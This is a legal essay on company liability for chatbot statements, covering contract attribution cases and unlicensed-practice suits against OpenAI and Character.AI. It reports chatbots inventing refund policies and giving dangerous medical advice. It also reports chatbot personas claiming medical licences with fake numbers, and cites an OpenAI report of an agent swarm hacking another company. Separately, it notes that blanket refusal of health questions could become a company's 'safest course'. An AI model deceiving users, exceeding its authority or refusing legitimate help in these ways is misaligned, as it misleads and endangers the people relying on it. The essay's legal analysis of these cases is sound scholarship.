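A contract claim would have brought Moffatt about the same amount, but for other customers the difference could be large. Suppose a shop's chatbot offers a $2,000 sofa for $1,200, the customer accepts, and the shop refuses to deliver. If they have a contract, she can generally claim the $800 she would have saved, however carefully the shop tested its chatbot. If she has only a claim for negligent misrepresentation, she must show that the shop was careless, and she recovers only what she lost by believing the message, which may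 be nothing if she has not paid yet.

Misrepresentation, however, can cover statements that promise nothing. Air Canada's chatbot described a refund procedure that did not exist, and in Searle's terms its reply was at least as much a representative (a statement of fact) as a commissive (a promise). A customer given a false description of a company's policy may have no promise to enforce, but she can still claim for the loss.

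The *Moffatt* ruling is a weak guide to how courts will treat language models. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman regrets that it contains so little about why Air Canada was negligent. The airline offered no information about its chatbot, and he thinks it might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the system. He also mentions a report that the chatbot did not use AI. If so, the case belongs with much older ones on programmed computers. In 1972 an American appeals court remarked, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," when it held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

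### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

American states settled part of the attribution question by statute long before language models existed. In 1999 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model laws for states to enact, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. The act applies when the parties have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from the circumstances.

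The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each one. A shop's chatbot fits that definition. Despite the name, the drafters considered such a program a tool rather than an agent in the legal sense. They wrote in their official comments that it has no will of its own and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

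Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Under the comments, the output of a person's electronic agent counts as that person's act. In one of their examples, a computer automatically orders goods when stock runs low, and the order is the owner's just as if an employee had typed it. The drafters wanted to prevent anyone from attributing the record to the machine. A company could still try to show that a record was not its act, for instance because a hacker had broken in.

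Section 14 answers the objection that nobody at the company meant to make the contract. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms, and an electronic agent can also form one with an individual. According to the comments, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine." This is a legal answer to the problem that Gubelmann and Tiehen raise for speech acts. The intention is that of the company that set up the system, and it need not cover any particular sentence.

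The drafters were thinking of programs that follow preset instructions, but they expected that software might one day learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically." They left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. A company could argue that using a language model does not amount to intending a promise nobody foresaw. The argument has some force, but it would be surprising if a rule meant to make automated contracts reliable stopped applying as the automation became more capable.

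Section 10 treats customers and companies differently when a message between them contains an error. A customer who orders ten chairs from a chatbot when she wanted one can cancel if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must notify the company promptly, return or destroy what she received as the company instructs, and have had no benefit from it. The company has no matching right. If its chatbot quotes $200 for a $2,000 sofa, the comments class this as a system error and leave it to the general law of mistake, unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching such errors. Broadly, that law lets a party that made a serious mistake on its own escape the contract if it did not bear the risk of the mistake and either the other side had reason to know of it or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A customer therefore has a good chance of keeping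 her bargain if the quote looked like a clearance price, but not if it was two dollars for a new sofa.

Under the act, ordinary contract law still determines questions such as whether "We'll refund you" was an offer, a term of an existing contract or a mere remark. Section 14 only stops the company from arguing that it isn't bound because no human was involved when the message was sent.

### Whose knowledge counts

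A claim of mistake depends on what the other side knew, but when software acts for both sides, possibly no one knew anything at the time. This happened in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided four to one.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that priced most of the exchange's orders, so the program lost access to outside market prices. The exchange's software then wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as borrowers who might be unable to repay it, and bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, whose trading software was offering ether at about ten bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate. In thirteen trades B2C2 received more than 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for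 breach of contract.

B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had deliberately set a fallback price of ten bitcoin so that the software could keep working when the exchange supplied too few prices. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had mistakenly believed they were buying at something like the market price, and B2C2 knew or ought to have known of their mistake.

The majority held that the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer, Boonen, from the time he wrote the program until the contract was made. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept such an offer, and whether he had meant to exploit that. The trial judge had found that Boonen was protecting his company against unusual conditions, so the defense failed. The majority also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange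 would operate, not about any term of the trades.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought it artificial to judge a contract by what a programmer had foreseen months earlier. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought, knowing the circumstances. Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" when he discovered the trades the next morning, and Mance found this decisive. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and he saw no reason why B2C2 should keep a windfall it could return without harming anyone.

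The majority's test does not carry over easily to language models, because the majority tied it to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input and cannot develop responses of their own. Boonen chose the ten bitcoin figure, so a court could ask why. Nobody at the furniture shop chose the words "or you get your money back," and the engineers who trained the model had probably never heard of the shop. But the problem in *Quoine* was how to determine what the party that gained from the mistake knew. When a shop says its chatbot made a mistake, that party is usually a human customer, whom a court can ask directly.

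### An agent or a tool

Agency law, with its rules on actual and apparent authority, is the other way to attribute a chatbot's words to a company. These rules are hard to apply to a chatbot because an agent is ordinarily a person who agrees to act for someone else and owes that person loyalty and obedience, while a program cannot agree to anything and has no legal duties. A customer also cannot sue a chatbot for exceeding its authority, as she might sue a clerk.

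Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that these difficulties concern whether the software is a legal person, and that the law can attribute its conduct to people and companies without settling that question. This seems right for apparent authority, which depends on what the company did and what the customer reasonably believed. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* lists things that might lead a customer to trust a company's chatbot, including branding on the interface, an official customer-service role and assurances in a conversational style. The customer is equally misled whether an employee or a chatbot makes the promise, and a secret instruction not to offer refunds should protect the company no more when a chatbot breaks it than when an employee does.

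Actual authority is harder to apply to a chatbot because it depends partly on how the agent understood its instructions. But the legal standard is what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have inferred, so a court could ask how a sensible employee would have read the shop's instructions to its chatbot. An employee told to "keep customers happy" might infer that she could waive a delivery fee, but not that she could give away a sofa.

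If the chatbot is a tool, as the drafters of the American statute thought, everything it writes is the shop's own statement, so the shop cannot argue that the chatbot exceeded its authority. The shop would have to argue that no reasonable customer would have taken the words seriously, or that it had made a mistake and the customer had reason to know. Like apparent authority, these arguments depend on what the customer could reasonably believe, so the two approaches should usually give the same result. The burden of proof may differ, though. A customer who relies on apparent authority generally has to show that her belief was reasonable, whereas a company that wants to escape a contract for mistake has to prove the mistake.

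### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China considered an actual promise by a chatbot and rejected every ground for attributing it to the company that ran the chatbot. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, describes the case. A user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. The news site Sixth Tone reported that the university had no such campus and that the chatbot kept insisting it did. The chatbot also wrote that Liang would receive 100,000 yuan if its information was wrong, and suggested that he take the matter to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the provider for 9,999 yuan.

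The court held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding declaration of its own. It found that this one was not the provider's agent, representative or messenger, and that there was no evidence the provider had used it as a tool to convey a decision to pay compensation. The court also held that Liang could not reasonably have relied on the promise, given how unpredictable such systems are. His claim over the false information also failed because the provider had taken reasonable care and he had shown no actual harm. Neither side appealed.

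The result seems right on those facts. The provider was not selling Liang anything that could come with a 100,000-yuan guarantee, and he had already caught the chatbot in an error when he chose to believe its offer. The furniture shop's customer has a much stronger case, because refunds are part of the shop's business and it put the chatbot there to discuss them. But some of the court's reasoning would help the shop too. If a chatbot's words bind a company only when they convey something the company had already decided, Moffatt would have lost, and a shop would have to honor its written refund policy but not a more generous one that the chatbot made up.

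In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached the opposite conclusion on attribution on May 12, 2026, in a case about misleading advertising. The chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had said that the company's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They were not, and two other specialist titles it gave them do not exist. A consumer association sued. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously on statistical probabilities, and that a contractor had built it and trained it only on accurate material from the company.

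The court called the chatbot a technical means that Aesthetify used to communicate with patients, and treated the false answers as the company's own conduct. It reasoned that the company had decided to use the chatbot and had enough control over it. After the complaint, Aesthetify had quickly stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter. The court also reasoned that the company could have foreseen the error, because patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications and a careful company would have checked those answers before launch. When Aesthetify argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes, the court replied that many people trust a computer's answer because they think machines err less than humans.

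The court banned the false claims, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation, and awarded the association 260 euros in costs. No patient was a party, and the court did not have to decide whether a promise was binding. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final as of June 2026.

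DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Hamm and *Moffatt* rulings together as a possible sign that courts will in effect hold companies strictly liable for what chatbots write on their websites. *Moffatt* required negligence, but Rivers inferred it from so little that "in effect" strict liability is a fair description. As of June 2026, the firm knew of no similar decision in the United States, but it pointed to a 2025 California law, AB 316. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the law bars a defendant that developed, modified or used the system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still contest causation and foreseeability.

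### Strict attribution and its limits

Ayres and Balkin give the best general argument for holding companies to what their software writes. They think replacing a person with a program should not lower the standard a company must meet. If an AI agent makes a contract for a company, the company should not be able to object that it did not know what the agent was doing. When the law considers a speaker's actual state of mind, it is often to protect human freedom, since people who fear liability for innocent errors may keep quiet. A program has no such freedom to protect, so the people and organizations that choose to use it should bear the costs of the risks it creates.

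This argument supports strict attribution, which is narrower than strict liability. When a model causes harm, for example by inventing crimes and attributing them to a real person, Ayres and Balkin would often make the company pay only if it had been negligent. On their view, a shop might have to honor every contract its chatbot makes but owe nothing for a false statement that reasonable testing would not have caught.

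The main argument for a malfunction defense, made by Mance, is that nobody should profit from an error that would be obvious to anyone who looked. This works well for a severed cable or a price 250 times too high. It is harder to apply to language models, because a model produces false promises the same way it produces true ones, and the false ones often look just as sensible. If every unwanted promise counted as a malfunction, the shop could keep the sales its chatbot made on terms it liked and disown the rest. The defense is fair only if the customer knew, or had good reason to know, that something had gone wrong, regardless of what engineers later find in the logs.

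The same limit makes sense for promises that exceed the chatbot's authority. Suppose a customer types, "Confirm that I can have this sofa for two dollars and that your answer is legally binding," and the chatbot confirms it. She has no good claim, because she knows that no shop would authorize this. Ayres and Balkin's principle does not help her either, since a human clerk's reply would not have bound the shop. The Hamm court expressly left open whether a company is responsible for statements that a user elicits with slanted questions. But a customer who asks for ten percent off and gets it has only bargained, and the shop should honor the discount even if it had instructed the chatbot not to give one. Whether a warning on the screen or the phrase "subject to contract" would change that depends largely on what the customer could reasonably believe.

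The customer may also use her own software to shop. If her program accepts an overnight offer from the shop's chatbot to sell a $2,000 sofa for $200, section 14 allows a contract even though no person has read the exchange. A court that followed the majority in *Quoine* would look for a programmer who had anticipated the error, and would probably find none on either side. Mance's test would still work, because the court could ask whether a reasonable shopper who saw the price in the morning would have thought it was a sale or a mistake.

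## When AI advice counts as practicing law or medicine

American states let only licensed people practice law or medicine, and they forbid everyone else from doing so, which is called unauthorized practice. If a chatbot tells a tenant to withhold her rent, the legal issue is whether the law lets anyone without a license give her that advice. She has no promise to enforce, unlike a customer who wants a shop to keep a promise its chatbot made. The chatbot's words are still advice even if the law forbids giving it. A court has to decide which words amount to practice, and who is practicing when a program writes them.

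### What turns words into practice

The official definitions are too broad to apply literally. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 1933 that practicing law includes "all advice to clients, and all action taken for them" in legal matters, a definition that the insurer Nippon Life (2026) quotes in a complaint against OpenAI. Pennsylvania defines medicine by its objectives, which are "the cure of diseases and the preservation of the health of man," according to the law firm Cooley's *AI chatbots medical claims draw regulatory scrutiny* (2026). Personal trainers also work to preserve people's health, so a literal reading could cover them.

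To decide whether someone is practicing law, courts usually look for whether they applied the law to one person's facts. Anyone may publish the general information that tenants can sometimes withhold rent. But telling a tenant "Your landlord has known about the boiler since the third, so hold back November's rent" is advice, because somebody has judged how the rule applies to that tenant's case.

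When it comes to drafting, courts also distinguish between copying down a customer's decisions and helping to make them, which is a lawyer's work. In 1978 the Florida Supreme Court ruled that Marilyn Brumbaugh, who ran a secretarial service and helped people with their own divorces, could sell forms and type in what customers had written, but could not tell them which forms they needed or how to fill them in.

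The medical equivalent is diagnosing or treating a particular person. California's statute covers anyone who "diagnoses, treats, operates for, or prescribes for" an ailment without a license. It defines diagnosis as an attempt "by any method, device, or procedure whatsoever," paid or unpaid, to establish whether a person has a disorder. This includes using a machine to reach a conclusion about someone's condition and telling them the result, though machines that measure height or weight are exempt. Diagnosis here means reaching a finding, so the ban, read literally, covers a friend who looks at a rash and says it is shingles.

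The remaining test is holding out, which means presenting oneself as a licensed professional by using a title or claiming a qualification. A person can do this without giving any advice. Pennsylvania bans holding out separately from practicing medicine, so an unlicensed man who puts "M.D." on his door breaks the law even if he has seen no patients.

### Books, forms and software

American courts drew much of the line between information and advice in disputes over self-help products. In 1965 Norman Dacey, an estate planner who was not a lawyer, published *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of mostly legal forms with instructions. The New York County Lawyers' Association took him to court, and an appeals court held that he had practiced law. New York's highest court reversed that decision in 1967, adopting the view of Harold Stevens, a judge who had dissented in the appeals court, that legal practice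 essentially means "the representation and the advising of a particular person in a particular situation." Dacey had never dealt with his readers individually, and none of them had confided in him.

Unlike a book, software can respond to a user's situation. Users of a program called Quicken Family Lawyer answered questions, and the program adapted its forms to their answers. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that this was the practice of law and banned the program's sale there. Within months, the Texas legislature changed its definition of practicing law to exclude software and websites that state "clearly and conspicuously" that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. A federal appeals court then lifted the ban.

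In 2007 another federal appeals court reached the opposite result in a California bankruptcy case, *In re Reynoso*. A company sold access to a website advertised as expert in bankruptcy law. Its software took a debtor's answers, chose which property he could protect from creditors, and supplied the legal citations. The court called this "personalized—albeit automated—counsel" and held that the company and its owner had practiced law. The court relied partly on the site's claims of expertise, and did not decide whether a more modest program would break the law.

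In 2011 a judge let Missouri customers proceed with a suit against LegalZoom, which sells documents that its software prepares from a questionnaire. The judge reasoned that the software could fill in a document only because people had programmed it to apply Missouri law to the customer's answers. The parties settled before trial.

In *Lola v. Skadden*, a 2015 overtime case, a federal appeals court said that a person doing tasks a machine could do entirely by itself is not practicing law. That remark could help AI companies. The court had in mind sorting documents by fixed criteria, which took no legal judgment. If the remark applied to everything a machine can now do, most of what lawyers do for their clients would no longer count as practicing law.

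Like Dacey, the developer of a general-purpose chatbot offers one product to the whole public and knows nothing about most users' problems. But a user can describe her lease and get an answer about it, so the argument that saved Dacey, that he had no contact with a particular person, is much less convincing for a chatbot. A chatbot also tailors its output to the user, as the bankruptcy software did, but to a much greater degree. Claims of expertise vary by company and sometimes by conversation.

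### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life's complaint is among the first to ask a court to apply these tests to a language model. Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, which had a group disability policy with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. (Some news reports wrongly call her a former employee of the insurer.) In 2019 the insurer accepted her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. It stopped paying in November 2021 because it decided she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled, and she sued a year later. They settled on January 2, 2024. The insurer made a payment, Dela Torre gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed her case with prejudice, meaning she could not bring it again.

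A year later she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and missing documents. He replied that the case could not be reopened. According to Nippon, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to get out of the settlement.

ChatGPT allegedly drafted her motion under Rule 60(b) of the federal civil procedure rules, which lets a court reopen a final judgment on limited grounds. She filed it on January 22, 2025, representing herself, and argued that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had seen some of the terms only later. The judge denied the motion three weeks later, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit."

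By then Dela Torre had sued two other companies, and in March 2025 she added Nippon to that case. Nippon says she filed 21 further motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the old case, and 44 motions and similar papers in the new one, along with 14 requests that the court accept facts without proof. It attributes all of these filings to ChatGPT, partly because their style matches ChatGPT's, including a scales-of-justice icon beside some headings. One filing cited a court ruling that does not exist.

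Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026, and made three claims.

- *Tortious interference with a contract.* OpenAI, through ChatGPT, knowingly induced Dela Torre to break the settlement.
- *Abuse of process.* OpenAI helped her use court procedures to harass Nippon.
- *Unlicensed practice of law.* OpenAI, through ChatGPT, gave her legal advice and drafted her court papers without a license.

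Nippon wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and orders that would stop OpenAI from helping Dela Torre or practicing law in Illinois.

According to Nippon, ChatGPT did work that licensing laws reserve for lawyers. It chose the rule, came up with the arguments and wrote a statement of facts for one person's case, which is far more than Brumbaugh could lawfully do for her customers. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* says the alleged conduct looks "a great deal like the practice of law." Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, thinks the case would be clear-cut if an unlicensed friend had given Dela Torre the same help. The law lets people represent themselves, but that exemption doesn't cover a friend who helps them.

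In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes its argument that the program isn't a person and "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill." The wording follows an old Illinois test, under which a service is the practice of law if it *requires* any degree of legal knowledge or skill. But that test applies to the service, so an impostor who knows no law still breaks the statute by drafting a client's motion. OpenAI's argument is also hard to reconcile with ChatGPT having passed the bar exam, which Nippon mentions.

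ChatGPT is not a person, but that probably doesn't matter much, because Nippon has sued OpenAI. In the California bankruptcy case, the court held the company and its owner responsible without asking whether their software was a person. The Illinois statute that Nippon relies on refers to a "person" who practices without a license, and its nineteenth-century drafters were thinking of individuals. But Illinois law generally allows "person" to include corporations, and a separate 1917 statute avoids the problem by banning corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish calls this law "the obvious fit," but Nippon did not include it in its complaint.

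OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's other two claims require. It describes ChatGPT as a program that predicts the most appropriate sequence of words. Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency, since it also praises ChatGPT as a tool that "advances access to justice." The two statements are compatible, because a good legal handbook also improves access to justice without knowing anything. Intent matters much less to the licensing claim, since the statute, as Nippon quotes it, bans practicing without a license regardless of intent.

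In its reply, Nippon shifted attention from ChatGPT to OpenAI, arguing that if ChatGPT is a tool, OpenAI is responsible for it under product liability law. It also argued that OpenAI showed the necessary intent in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. Nippon cited Gervais and Nay's work on AI agents that persist, adapt and plan, traits the law often treats as signs of intent. OpenAI answered that persistence is not enough and that the AI must have "desired" the outcome. Nippon then filed OpenAI's own report on an incident in which a swarm of AI agents, which OpenAI described as "hyperfocused" on a goal, hacked into another company.

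The report weakens OpenAI's argument that its models only predict words, but it doesn't help Nippon much with its interference claim. Nippon has to show that OpenAI knew about this settlement and intended Dela Torre to break it. An agent's pursuit of a hacking goal in one setting is poor evidence of what a chatbot was doing in another, and a company that uses software to scan conversations for safety problems doesn't obviously know about every contract users mention.

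OpenAI's best argument may be a simpler one. It told the court that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool for that, and that dealing with bad arguments was the job of the judge in her own cases. On this view she is like one of Dacey's readers. Her case differs because ChatGPT could comment on a letter from her lawyer, which Dacey's book could not do.

Nippon may also be the wrong party to complain. Kalish recounts an 1841 Illinois case, *Robb v. Smith*, in which the state's highest court said that the licensing law protects a litigant "against the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders." Nippon was the opponent of the person who received the advice. The statute as Nippon quotes it makes unlicensed practice a contempt of court and contains nothing about paying the other side's legal bills. Courts have their own interest in AI legal advice,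 because two recent studies cited by Kalish flagged AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers. But that is a reason for a court or a prosecutor to act, and only indirectly a reason to compensate an insurer. Nippon's case was still pending on October 9, 2026.

### Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, whose site Character.AI lets users create and talk to chatbot characters. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie. Her description on the site read, "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

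The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to hold licenses in Britain and Pennsylvania, and gave an invalid Pennsylvania license number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

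Petrie-Flom Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* describes the suit as apparently the first by a state medical board against an AI chatbot under a medical practice act. The board argues that the company practiced medicine unlawfully by letting the character present itself to the public as a licensed doctor. It does not allege that anyone was hurt or that the chatbot gave wrong medical information, and it doesn't need to, because Pennsylvania's courts can issue an order against unlawful practice without proof that any individual was injured.

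Character Technologies points to disclaimers in its chats that tell users that characters are not real people and that everything they write is fiction. Its defense is like that of an actor who recites a license number in a hospital drama. She has not held herself out as a doctor, because the audience knows she is acting. The defense is reasonable for much of what people do on a role-playing site. It is weaker when a user stops playing and asks whether the doctor is licensed in his state, since he may really want to know. The investigator knew he was talking to a chatbot, so his conversation is better evidence of what the product will write than of what users believe.

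Character.AI might argue that a user, not the company, held Emilie out as licensed, since the petition describes the platform's more than eighteen million characters as the work of users. But the company ran the model that generated the license number, and Emilie's creator probably didn't choose that number. The Hamm court treated a chatbot's false claims about doctors' titles as the clinic's own conduct for similar reasons, although that clinic had put the chatbot on its website to talk about those doctors.

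In June 2026, White reported in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (2026) that the news organization Spotlight PA had tested ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. On each one, a reporter picked an existing doctor character or, where necessary, typed a description to create one. He then presented made-up symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Bots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave false license numbers when asked.

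Where the reporter had asked for a doctor, the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would encounter. It does show that the sites had no reliable check on invented license numbers a month after the state had sued over one. The Petrie-Flom essay predicts that companies will soon train their chatbots not to make such claims, which would make Emilie's case an outlier. The companies have a reason to do this, but Spotlight PA's results suggest that they hadn't yet done it on sites where users ask characters to play doctors.

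### The California suits

Several people have sued OpenAI in California over medical advice from ChatGPT, which does not usually claim to be a doctor. Their accounts are allegations, and each case also includes ordinary claims such as negligence or a defective product.

The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI on May 12, 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), the family says that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drug use, but that a later model recommended drug combinations and amounts to suit the experience he wanted. They argue that in doing so, ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. It said that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical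 care.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI in July. His lawyers say in the complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, that he uploaded his medical records to ChatGPT, which diagnosed a nervous system disorder and wrote him a recovery plan. ChatGPT allegedly told him to rest in a recliner and to treat his dizzy spells as serious only after eight to ten more. On July 13, 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him, hours after ChatGPT had reassured him about tenderness in his groin. According to the complaint, his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots.

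In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death earlier in the year. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes another suit, this one over ChatGPT's advice on treating a man's mental health problems.

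Winters's lawyers use the licensing law to make negligence easier to prove. Normally a plaintiff has to show that the defendant was careless. Under California's evidence code, a court presumes carelessness if the defendant broke a statute, the violation caused the injury, the injury is of a kind the statute was meant to prevent, and the plaintiff is someone the statute was meant to protect. OpenAI would then have to prove that it took proper care. Winters fits the last two conditions far better than Nippon does, since he is the person who received the advice. His lawyers will have more trouble showing that OpenAI broke the statute.

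If Winters's account is accurate, ChatGPT diagnosed him in the ordinary sense of the word. It named a disorder, linked it to his records and told him how to treat it. California's definition covers diagnosis "by any method," so OpenAI could not easily argue that diagnosis by software falls outside it. OpenAI could argue that Winters was consulting a reference work, or that the statute applies only to people who present themselves as healers.

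California has an exemption for unlicensed practitioners, such as herbalists, who tell clients in writing that they are not licensed physicians. It doesn't cover a practitioner who recommends stopping prescribed medicine, or who willfully diagnoses and treats someone in circumstances that risk serious harm. Winters's lawyers argue that OpenAI cannot use it. The exemption would also be hard to apply in the epilepsy case, because the alleged advice was to reduce a prescribed drug.

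### AB 489 and the New York bill

California passed a law, AB 489, about chatbots that pose as professionals. The state already prohibited unlicensed people from using terms or letters that suggest they have a health care license. The bill set out to stop companies from indicating through an AI system that a licensed professional is giving the advice, according to Nixon Peabody's *Proposed California law seeks to curb AI tools impersonating health care providers* (2025).

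The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and has two main parts. The first makes the existing rules on titles enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses the banned terms in its advertising or "functionality," which includes what a chatbot writes in conversation. The second bans wording that "indicates or implies" that a natural person with the appropriate license is providing the care, advice, reports or assessments.

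AB 489 would make a case like Emilie's simple to bring in California, because the regulator could proceed directly against the company without having to argue that a corporation had practiced medicine. It helps Winters much less. He was injured almost six months before the law took effect, and his lawyers give no example of ChatGPT claiming a license or saying it was human. They argue that its confident tone and its use of his medical history implied a licensed professional. That reading seems strained, since a person can find a chatbot authoritative while knowing that no human doctor is typing. It would also make a clear ban on false titles vague by extending it to chatbots that only sound knowledgeable.

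New York legislators have considered a broader rule. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that when Nippon sued in March 2026, the legislators were advancing a bill to bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to let affected users sue the companies. The bill had not become law at that point. The text of the bill, S7263, covers more than the impersonation described in its official summary. It would make a company liable if its chatbot gave any "substantive response, information, or advice" that, if given by a person, would be the crime of unlicensed practice or of misusing a professional title. The company could not avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot. The bill therefore combines a holding-out rule with a practice rule, and it keeps whatever is unclear about the existing definitions of practice.

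### Choosing between the two rules

Suppose a man sends three chatbots a photograph of a painful rash. The first replies, "I'm Dr. Lee, licensed in Pennsylvania. Keep it clean, and see someone if it spreads." The second writes, "You have shingles. It will clear up by itself, so cancel your appointment." The third writes, "A painful rash in a band on one side of the body is often shingles. Treatment works best in the first three days, so see a doctor today."

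A holding-out rule covers only the first reply, in which the chatbot falsely claims a title. The rule is easy to apply, because a regulator can ask a chatbot whether it has a license and check the number, as Pennsylvania did. A company can also comply without deciding what counts as medicine. But the first reply is fairly harmless apart from the lie, and the rule misses the second, which might do real damage.

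A practice rule covers the second reply, but it may also cover the third, which is the one the man most needs. The third chatbot applied medical knowledge to his symptoms, and California's definition of diagnosis, read literally, would include that. These broad definitions do little harm with human advisers, because prosecutors have no interest in advice between friends. That restraint is harder to rely on when one company advises millions of people. Winters's lawyers say OpenAI has acknowledged that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for medical advice. If every tailored answer were unlicensed practice, the company's safest course would be to refuse health questions or answer them so generally that the man with the rash might wait a week.

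The Petrie-Flom essay shows that the line is especially hard to draw in mental health, where conversation is itself a treatment. A chatbot can go from offering sympathy to asking about symptoms to suggesting exercises, with no obvious point at which therapy begins. With a human therapist, an appointment or a bill helps to show that treatment is taking place. A chatbot is always available, usually for a flat fee or for free, and people can use the same chat window to get help with homework and to talk about despair. Some states have responded with laws specifically on AI therapy.

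A narrower practice rule could borrow from California's exemption and focus on advice that creates a risk of serious harm, such as telling someone to stop a prescribed drug or avoid seeing a doctor. It would cover the second reply but not the third, and it would cover both Winters's case and the epilepsy case if the allegations are true. The rule would work less well for law, where bad advice seldom puts anyone in hospital but can lead to a tenant losing her home. Because it would regulate the advice a company's chatbot gives rather than what the chatbot claims to be, it would also be more exposed than a ban on false titles to the free speech objections at issue in the Supreme Court case *Chiles v. Salazar*.

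## How free speech law limits the licensing of advice

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, limits a state's power to decide who may give advice and what they may say. When someone challenges a licensing rule, the court first decides whether the rule restricts speech or conduct, and that decision often settles the case. If the rule restricts speech because of its content, the court usually applies strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. States usually lose under this test. If the rule restricts conduct and affects speech only incidentally, the state may only have to show that the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, and it usually wins. Courts sometimes apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a rule that doesn't restrict much more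 speech than necessary.

Surgery is clearly conduct. Legal advice and talk therapy are harder to classify as speech or conduct because they consist of words, as does almost everything a chatbot produces.

### From Lowe to NIFLA

The Securities and Exchange Commission revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an investment adviser, partly because he had been convicted of taking a client's money, but he kept publishing investment newsletters. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court let him continue because it read the federal statute as exempting publishers like him. Justice Byron White, writing for himself and two other justices, thought the statute did cover Lowe, so he had to consider the First Amendment. In his view, someone who takes a client's affairs "personally in hand" and exercises judgment for that client is practicing a profession, and the government may require a license. Without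 that personal relationship, a licensing rule restricts speech. White would have protected Lowe's newsletters because they gave every subscriber the same advice. New York's highest court had protected Dacey's book on probate for much the same reason.

Many lower courts adopted White's test, although it never had a majority on the Supreme Court. How it applies to chatbots is unclear, because ChatGPT can tailor its advice to a tenant even when nobody at OpenAI has taken her affairs in hand. A court would have to decide whether a program can exercise judgment on her behalf, or whether the company does so by offering the program.

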